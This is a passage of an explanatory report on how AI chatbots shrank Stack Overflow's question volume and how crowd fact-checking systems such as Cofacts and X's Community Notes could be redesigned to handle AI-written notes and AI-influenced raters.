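The database leaves out deleted questions. Users and moderators have had longer to delete old questions than new ones, so the true fall is probably steeper.

Questions had already dropped by 47 percent before ChatGPT existed. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) attributes the drop partly to strict moderation, which led users to close or vote down nearly half of newcomers' questions. Chatbots accept badly worded questions, so strict moderation may have made the later collapse worse by giving beginners a reason to leave once they had somewhere else to ask.

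To separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming sites for users in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two were for mathematics, which it did poorly at the time. The comparison used this model:

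**log(weekly posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, otherwise 0) + error**

The site effect accounts for each site's usual size, and the week effect accounts for anything that moved all five sites together, such as a holiday. β then measures how much further Stack Overflow fell than the others. This extra fall averaged 15 percent over the first six months and had reached 25 percent by the end of that period. Weekly questions and answers on Stack Overflow fell by a third, from around 60,000 to 40,000, which is consistent with a 25 percent effect if the comparison sites lost about 11 percent over the same period.

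The researchers called 25 percent a lower bound because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions. The method works only while the comparison sites are mostly unaffected by AI. Models are now good at mathematics and widely available, so it can't show how much of the fall to 969 is due to AI. The timing still points strongly to AI. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers in the company's annual survey who used AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025.

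### Which questions and people left

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the votes posts received hardly changed in the first six months. The average should have risen if mostly bad posts had disappeared, so the finding gives little support to the idea that chatbots took over only the repetitive questions and left a smaller but better site.

Over a longer period, the mix of questions did change. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent. Basic questions declined most in popular subjects, on which language models had plenty of training data.

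But the number of advanced questions can fall even as their share rises. If Python's percentages applied to the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen by 86 percent, from about 16,400 in November 2022 to about 2,250 in December 2025. Basic questions would have fallen from about 36,000 to about 290. The loss of advanced questions matters because they are the ones for which a public record of experts' disagreements and corrections is most useful.

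Studies differ on who stopped contributing. According to Wu and colleagues, *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* found the strongest decline among new users, while another study found large losses among heavy users. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines at every level of experience. More recently, Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that people with high reputations were leaving at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). The findings may differ partly because they cover different periods, since beginners could get good help from the first chatbots, while experts had less reason to leave until few questions were worth answering.

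Even the apparent growth in answers from habitual askers came from a shrinking group. Kim, Vitale and colleagues report that the askers who still posted answers wrote more of them on average, but only 3,413 did so in the year after ChatGPT's release, compared with 7,308 in the year before. Some of this drop was inevitable, because the researchers chose people who had been active in the earlier year. Many of those who stopped had written few answers, so the average rose without them.

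The company behind Stack Overflow disputes that the site is dying. Its senior vice president of community wrote in October 2026 that such predictions "confuse a change in how people access knowledge" with the disappearance of the knowledge, as quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The site still holds more than 24 million questions, and AI models have learned from them. But an archive can't cover software that came out last month. When a chatbot makes a mistake about a new library and the programmer finds the fix, the correction stays in a private conversation unless someone posts it.

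Grok may draw some people away from Community Notes in a similar way, though the evidence for this is weaker. Other readers can also still see a misleading post on X and propose a note, whereas Stack Overflow users can't answer a question that nobody posts.

A smaller site is also easier to overwhelm with AI answers. Stack Overflow gets 969 questions a month, or about 32 a day, and one person with a chatbot could answer all of them in a morning. In 2022, thousands of AI answers overwhelmed a large body of volunteers. A few dozen a day might now outnumber the human answers, and fewer people are left to test them by running the code.

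### Cofacts

Cofacts, a volunteer fact-checking forum in Taiwan, keeps questions public even when AI replies first. People forward suspicious messages to its chatbot, often from private conversations in the messaging app LINE. If volunteers have already answered the same message, the chatbot returns their replies. If not, the message can go into a public database, where anyone can reply with sources and other users can rate the reply as helpful or unhelpful.

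While a message is waiting for a volunteer, Cofacts can show an AI-generated reply, labeled as a machine's preliminary analysis, with a warning that nobody has checked the message yet. The user gets an answer without waiting, as Stack Overflow's users do when they turn to a chatbot, but the forwarded message stays where volunteers can find it. If the AI is wrong, someone can still write a better reply for the next person who receives the same rumor.

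This arrangement depends on volunteers continuing to answer. A person satisfied with the AI's analysis may not come back for a human reply, and a volunteer may turn to messages with no reply at all. Cofacts could test whether the AI text reduces volunteer replies by withholding it from a random selection of new messages and counting how many in each group receive a volunteer's reply within a week.

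Readers also have fewer ways to catch a mistake than programmers do. A programmer can run code to see whether it fails, but someone who forwards a rumor about contaminated food can't test it that way. They need a source, such as a notice from the food safety agency, and have to check that it concerns the same product and date. This is easy when a volunteer's reply links to the notice, but an AI analysis that only advises caution gives them no source to check.

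## Design changes that could keep crowd judgment informative

A platform can change who rates notes, which notes those people see and how it counts their ratings. X has already made some of these changes. Researchers have tested others on past data or in surveys, but several are only proposals.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Only people may rate | AI raters that share mistakes | X's policy |
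| AI raters with reduced weight | Too few ratings | Proposed |
| Routing raters to promising notes | Good notes that few people rate | Partly in use on X and Meta |
| Publishing by precedent | Slow publication | Simulated on X's past data |
| Supernotes | One-sided or incomplete notes | Tested in a survey experiment |
| Named operators, with limits for each | A few operators write most notes | X labels AI notes but limits accounts, not operators |
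| Less weight for correlated raters | Shared mistakes counted many times | Proposed |
| Rating before seeing AI advice | Raters who copy a chatbot | Proposed |
| Automatic source checks | Citations that don't support the note | In X's own AI writer, for posts with media |
| Regular expert audits | Errors that raters miss | Proposed, after one-off studies |

### People or software as raters

X lets software write Community Notes but leaves the ratings to people. Li and colleagues defend this division because they fear that the program could otherwise become another form of top-down fact-checking, which much of the public distrusts. They suggest verifying that each rating account belongs to a different person, without revealing who that is, and limiting each account's influence. Verification would keep out automated accounts, but a verified person could still ask a chatbot how to rate a note.

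Purnell wants AI to rate notes too, because raters' time is Community Notes' scarcest resource. He would train several models on past ratings from across the political spectrum, so that each represented a different viewpoint. Their first assessments would bring promising notes to people sooner. AI ratings would count for less than human ones, carry a label in the public data and undergo regular checks for bias.

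Giving each AI rating less weight than a human one doesn't limit AI raters' total influence, because software can cast any number of ratings. If each AI rating counted for a twentieth of a human one, 200 would weigh as much as the ten human ratings a note usually needs. To limit that influence, X would have to cap the combined weight of AI ratings on each note. Giving the AI raters different viewpoints may not help much, because a "conservative" rater and a "liberal" rater running on the same model can misread a source in the same way.

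AI scores would be safer if they only set the order in which people see notes. A wrong score could delay a good note, perhaps indefinitely, but it couldn't get a false one published on its own.

Purnell also wants to encourage more people to rate. The main reward for rating well is permission to write notes, which means little to people who only want to rate. He suggests badges and leaderboards, then early access to new features, and finally material rewards such as free X subscriptions, which he considers the easiest to abuse. If X tied these rewards to matching the final verdict, raters would have even more reason to guess what others will say.

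### Routing raters' attention

In June 2026, 54 percent of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, according to Miller and colleagues. Purnell proposes a queue that sends raters first to notes by writers with high verdict success rates. He writes that X's queue ignores a writer's record, but Miller and colleagues report that X already gives top writers priority in the notifications it sends to raters. Purnell's proposal would give priority to other writers with good records too.

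The extra ratings would take little time. Purnell counted 7,040 AI notes that lacked only ratings. If each needed ten more, at his estimate of a minute and a half per rating, raters would spend 1,760 hours on them, about a quarter of the time they spent marking AI notes as unnecessary. If 29.4 percent of these notes then succeeded, the share Li and Bakker found among AI notes with at least 50 ratings, X would gain about 2,070 visible notes, or one for every 34 additional ratings.

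Like X's quotas, a queue based on past success would favor safe subjects, and newcomers would wait behind writers with long records. X could reserve a fifth of raters' attention for notes chosen at random. This would help newcomers build a record, and X could compare the random notes with the queued ones to see whether the queue picks better notes than chance does.

Meta ranks notes in its rating feed by how recent and how viral the post is, and may show notes that contributors already find helpful more prominently, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. Showing these notes more prominently directs raters to notes close to publication, but it also makes their ratings less independent. A note that its first few raters find helpful is shown to more people, who can infer from its position that others liked it.

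Li and colleagues suggest grouping nearly identical notes and showing raters a small, varied selection. This would help when several AI writers find the same article and write the same correction. Suppose 50 people rate five such notes, ten people each, and every note would score 0.50 without the pull toward zero. Laprevotte estimates that this pull is equivalent to nine ghost ratings, which would lower each note's score to 0.26 and keep it hidden. If all 50 people rated a single version instead, it would score 0.42, high enough to be shown.

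Platforms can also get more use out of raters' work by reusing approved notes. Li and colleagues propose that when a note is matched to another post making the same claim, people should be able to reject the match without rejecting the note. Meta already asks contributors whether a note fits identical or nearly identical posts, and adds it if enough of them agree. Raters then only have to judge whether the note is relevant, since others have already judged its content.

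### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a way to publish notes that raters like but that have too few ratings to meet X's threshold for publication. His rule publishes a note if the evidence from its raters is at least as strong as the evidence behind several notes that X published earlier. The rule compares only ratings, so a note about a flood could qualify by comparison with notes about football transfers.

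The rule first adjusts each rating for the rater's generosity. If Ana's ratings average 0.6 and she marks a note as helpful, she adds 0.4 to its support. If Dev's average 0.7 and he marks it as not helpful, he adds 0.7 to its opposition. A cap limits how much any one rating can count. The rule then adds up four quantities on each side of the spectrum: support, opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the center (a rater factor of at least 0.35 in either direction).

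This invented example compares a new note with two published ones:

| Left / right | New note | Published note A | Published note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 3.2 / 2.6 | 2.5 / 2.1 | 2.8 / 2.9 |
| Opposition | 0.4 / 0.6 | 1.3 / 1.5 | 0.9 / 1.0 |
| Ratings | 10 / 9 | 9 / 8 | 9 / 8 |
| Ratings from far raters | 3 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 |

The new note beats A because it does at least as well on all eight numbers. It doesn't beat B, which has more support on the right. To be published, a note must meet four conditions:

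1. It beats at least five published notes, its precedents.
2. No note that X rejected beats it.
3. Its total support is at least 3.0, or about eight typical helpful ratings.
4. It would still meet the first three conditions if one more person on either side opposed it as strongly as the cap allows.

If the cap is 0.8, one more opponent would raise the new note's opposition to 1.2 on the left or 1.4 on the right. Both figures are still below A's, so A remains a valid precedent. The note needs at least four other valid precedents.

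Laprevotte proves that under this rule, if one note qualifies, any note with evidence at least as strong also qualifies, and a supportive rating can never disqualify a note. Under X's scoring, a supportive rating can disqualify a note. Suppose a note has 21 ratings and 12 points of approval that generosity and viewpoint don't explain. With nine ghost ratings, its score is 12 ÷ 30, or exactly 0.40. If another rater likes it 0.2 points more than the model predicts, the score becomes 12.2 ÷ 31, or 0.394, and the note falls below the 0.40 threshold.

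These proofs assume that the list of precedents and the estimates of each rater's generosity and viewpoint stay fixed, and that nobody changes or deletes a rating. On X, the estimates change as people rate more notes. The proofs cover only how the rule treats ratings, so they don't guarantee that a published note is true.

Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 10, 2025, and August 30, 2026, with older notes as precedents. He left out the ratings that X requests from randomly selected contributors and used them afterward to grade the results:

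| | X's system | Precedent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notes published | 91,670 | 105,019 |
| Published by both | 69,074 | 69,074 |
| Published by only one | 22,596 | 35,945 |
| Helpful share of requested ratings, notes published by only one | 86.5% | 85.8% |

If X added the rule to its current system, it would publish 39.2 percent more notes. For notes published under both the rule and the current system, the rule was a median of 0.9 hours faster, even after Laprevotte allowed for delays in X's processing. The mean gain was 9.3 hours because X published some notes very late.

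The added notes were slightly worse than X's published notes overall, which had a helpful share of 90.8 percent. Of the added notes that the rule published before their status locked, about a third no longer met the rule's conditions when it locked. If X kept rechecking these notes until their status locked, it would keep 22,351 extra notes with a helpful share of 91.0 percent. All these helpful shares cover only notes with at least three requested ratings, and many notes have fewer.

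X might get a similar benefit more simply by lowering the 0.40 bar to 0.31, which would add about as many notes as the precedent rule, but with a helpful share of 83.8 percent. Since late 2025, X has also used a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. When Laprevotte loosened his copy of that model, the notes added only by the loosened copy scored about two points higher than those added only by his rule.

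The rule would make removing notes harder and publishing them easier. Under it, one established account could remove 5.6 percent of published notes, down from 24.4 percent, but five coordinated accounts could publish 17.7 percent of waiting notes, up from 4.0 percent. A stricter version, which requires a note to qualify even without one of its supportive ratings, lowers the share that five accounts could publish to 11.9 percent. It also cuts the number of added notes to 19,927 and the median time gained to ten minutes.

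Precedent mostly shortens the wait for publication, because each note still needs its own raters. The added notes had a median of 50 ratings. Notes published by precedent also don't make it easier for later notes to qualify, since any note that beats them also beats the five precedents used to publish them. But in the test, the rule ignored ratings from people who first rated after November 10, 2025, because it had no estimate of their generosity or viewpoint. X would have to update these estimates regularly, or the rule would ignore a growing share of new ratings.

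Raters who use AI could cause a less visible loss. Suppose a precedent has 20 ratings from people who judged independently. If raters' errors now correlate at 0.1, the effective-number formula implies that 20 new ratings carry only about as much information as seven independent ones. A new note could then match the precedent on all eight measures with about a third of the information. X's fixed bar has the same weakness, but the precedent rule explicitly treats old and new ratings as equivalent evidence.

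### Supernotes

*Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) addresses posts whose notes have all failed to win agreement. In one example, a post said that President Biden had promised to cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if reelected. It had three notes, none of which had a verdict. One said he had no authority to do this, another made the same point in a combative tone, and the third said his administration planned to ban medical debt from credit reports. The Supernote combined the legal point and the planned ban in neutral language and kept a link for each.

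To make a Supernote, a language model writes 100 candidates from different selections of the existing notes. It is not allowed to add links of its own. A second model, trained on 2.1 million past ratings, predicts how people with different rater factors would rate each candidate. The software runs these predictions through the bridging algorithm and chooses the candidate with the highest score.

This simulated jury also gives some idea of how well AI raters might work. In 70 percent of tests on existing notes, it picked the one that real raters had scored highest, almost twice the rate of random guessing. That accuracy is useful for sorting notes but would be a weak basis for publishing them without human ratings.

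In a survey experiment, 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, compared Supernotes with the best existing notes without knowing which was which. They preferred the Supernote 75.2 percent of the time. However, the experiment included only posts where the model had predicted that the Supernote would win and clear the publication bar. When the researchers scored the participants' ratings with the bridging algorithm, Supernotes averaged 0.32 and existing notes 0.24, both below the publication bar of 0.40. Each note had only about five ratings, which may have kept the scores low.

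Participants also thought that Supernotes had better sources, although every link came from the existing notes. They may have valued seeing several links together, and the neutral wording may also have made the links seem more trustworthy. If three notes relied on the same mistaken article, a Supernote could repeat the error without the partisan tone that might have made raters suspicious. De and colleagues check that links are valid, but leave to future work the question of whether the linked pages support the claims.

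Supernotes also arrive late, because people or AI must write the original notes first. In the experiment, the software waited an hour after the third note. X would also have to decide how to credit the original writers, who currently earn credit when their notes are displayed.

### Naming the operators

X shows raters which notes come from AI, and the Community Writer's published code lists the accounts it has used, but other developers can stay anonymous. Purnell suggests that X reward or require transparency, partly so that others could replace a productive AI writer if it disappeared. He also suggests suspending AI writers that consistently do badly, which goes further than the current quotas tied to hit rate.

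A public register could list each operator's accounts, language model and search tool, with the dates of major changes. It would need frequent updates because, as Miller and colleagues point out, an AI writer may change over time or combine several writing methods in one account. Researchers could then tell whether ten AI writers are separate sources of judgment or all use Grok.

Knowing who runs an AI writer might sway raters, which is why Meta hides authors' names. X could avoid this by putting the register in its public data and leaving it off the rating form. Hobbyists who fear harassment could register with X under their real names and appear publicly under pseudonyms.

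Limits per operator would have a more obvious drawback. In June, the Community Writer submitted notes about 1,430 times a day and got helpful notes on about 130 posts. If X applied its limit of 500 notes a day to each operator instead of each account, the Community Writer would have to drop almost two-thirds of its submissions. If it had dropped them at random, it would have gotten helpful notes on only about 45 posts a day. The loss would be smaller if it kept its most promising drafts, and other writers would cover some of the posts it missed.

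X could instead delay the largest operator's notes by an hour on a random selection of posts. This would give others a chance to write first and let X measure how often they do, but some false posts would go uncorrected for longer.

### Giving shared errors less weight

In the earlier example, 30 raters who copied a chatbot reduced a crowd of 100 to about ten effective raters. If X counted the 30 as one, the crowd would be worth 71. For a group of equally accurate raters whose errors correlate with one another but not with anyone else's, the best weight for each member is:

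**weight = 1 ÷ [1 + (group size − 1) × ρ]**

If 30 raters have a correlation (ρ) of 1 with one another, each gets a weight of 1/30, so the group counts as one person. If ρ is 0.3, each gets a weight of about 0.10, and the group counts as about three people.

Finding these groups is difficult because raters can agree for good reasons. Ten doctors who recognize the same false claim about a drug may vote alike on many medical notes, and giving them less weight would discard their expertise. X would need notes whose accuracy had been independently checked to tell shared knowledge from shared error. Comparing individual raters is also impractical because a thousand people form 499,500 pairs, and most pairs have rated few of the same notes.

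Weighting would be easier for groups that X can identify, such as AI raters built on the same model. For notes, Li and colleagues suggest that the algorithm could consider whether the author was a person, an AI or a person using AI, so that polished writing doesn't count for too much. Laprevotte cites a 2026 proposal by Goyal and colleagues to give each rater a quality score. This would reduce the influence of unreliable raters, but two accurate raters who rely on the same chatbot could both score highly.

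### Rating before seeing advice

X could keep judgments independent by asking people to rate a note before showing them any AI analysis. They could then read arguments for and against the note, written by the pair of AI models that Li and colleagues propose, and give a second rating, with X storing both. Berger and colleagues found that separate judgments were more accurate than AI-advised ones, which supports this order, though nobody appears to have tested it on Community Notes.

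Suppose seven of ten people rate a note as helpful, and six of them change their minds after reading the AI's claim that the cited article is about a different year. X shouldn't count this as six people independently finding an error. It could ask a few new raters to open the article and check whether the AI got the year right.

The two ratings would also show how much AI advice changes people's votes, which X's public data can't show now. But the extra step would take time from volunteers who already leave many notes unrated, and X couldn't stop anyone from asking Grok first. Meta doesn't let contributors change their ratings, which preserves their first judgment but also prevents them from correcting mistakes they notice later.

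### Checking whether the source supports the note

The Community Writer already compares posts with the pages its notes cite, but only if the posts contain images or video. X could offer a similar check for all notes. Software would split a note into claims, find the relevant passage on each cited page and compare it with the claim. For the note about the "No Kings" protest, the software could have flagged that none of the cited pages showed the footage was old.

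Such a check would also sometimes be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes contain a claim their source doesn't support, and the software catches 80 percent of these but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It would flag 80 unsupported notes and 45 supported ones. If X blocked every flagged note, only 20 of the remaining 875 would be unsupported, but readers would lose 45 sound corrections.

X could instead show raters the passage the software found, or tell them that it found none. A rater could then compare the claim with that passage without searching a long article or trusting the software's verdict. This wouldn't work for pages that the software can't open. X shouldn't count those pages as failed checks, because doing so would lead writers to avoid citing them.

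### Regular expert audits

None of these changes would tell X how many visible notes are wrong. It could find out by having specialists regularly check a random sample. The number of notes they need depends on the expected error rate, *p*, and the acceptable margin of error, *d*:

**notes needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²**

The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, in which 95 percent of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the mean. For an error rate near 5 percent and a margin of 2 points, the required sample is 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02², or about 456 notes. A margin of 1 point would require about 1,825. The required sample size hardly depends on how many notes X publishes, as long as the sample is a small part of the total.

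If two specialists each spent an hour on every note, checking 456 notes would take 912 hours and cost about $50,000 at the $55.11 an hour that Purnell uses to value fact-checking. Doctors or lawyers would charge more. Comparing AI and human notes would require a sample of 456 of each. If both had error rates near 5 percent, the estimated difference would have a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points, so the audit could miss a small gap.

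The specialists would need separate samples of rejected and undecided notes, and they shouldn't know how people had rated any note. These independently checked notes are needed to estimate ρ, and X could also use them to train its AI writer on accuracy as well as approval.

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network proposed that Meta automatically approve certified fact-checkers' notes or give their votes more weight, according to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026). Either change would speed up corrections, but readers who distrust fact-checkers might then distrust the notes too. Experts could instead audit the crowd's accuracy without overruling its decisions.

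### What X, Meta and TikTok release

An outside auditor needs a complete list of notes to draw a random sample. X publishes its notes, ratings and code, while Meta had released neither comparable data nor its code by December 2025, according to DiResta and Mantzarlis (2025). Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, told the Oversight Board that researchers must have access to Meta's data for independent evaluation.

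Meta has said it plans to release data similar to X's, including note text, ratings, status histories and requests for notes. The Oversight Board reported in March 2026 that these data were not yet available and that Meta had given the Board only summary figures, in confidence. In June, Meta promised to share more details about the program but did not commit to a public dataset, according to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*. By September, people could view published notes, but Meta was still "working on" ways to share information about how the system works.

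| What an auditor needs | X | Meta | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published notes | Downloadable | Viewable | No public feed found |
| Rejected and undecided notes | Downloadable | Not released | Not released |
| Individual ratings | Downloadable | Not released | Not released |
| Scoring code | Public | Not released | Not released |

On Meta's platforms, an auditor could check visible notes for errors, but couldn't learn which accurate notes raters had rejected or whether a few accounts had changed the outcome. TikTok gives auditors even less information. When Indicator reviewed 100 Footnotes, as TikTok calls its notes, it found no feed of the ones users had rated helpful.

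Researchers can also request TikTok data under the EU's Digital Services Act, but only through Ireland's media regulator, according to TikTok's *Vetted researcher data access*. A request for Footnotes ratings might not qualify, because the law covers research into risks in the EU and Footnotes launched in the United States.
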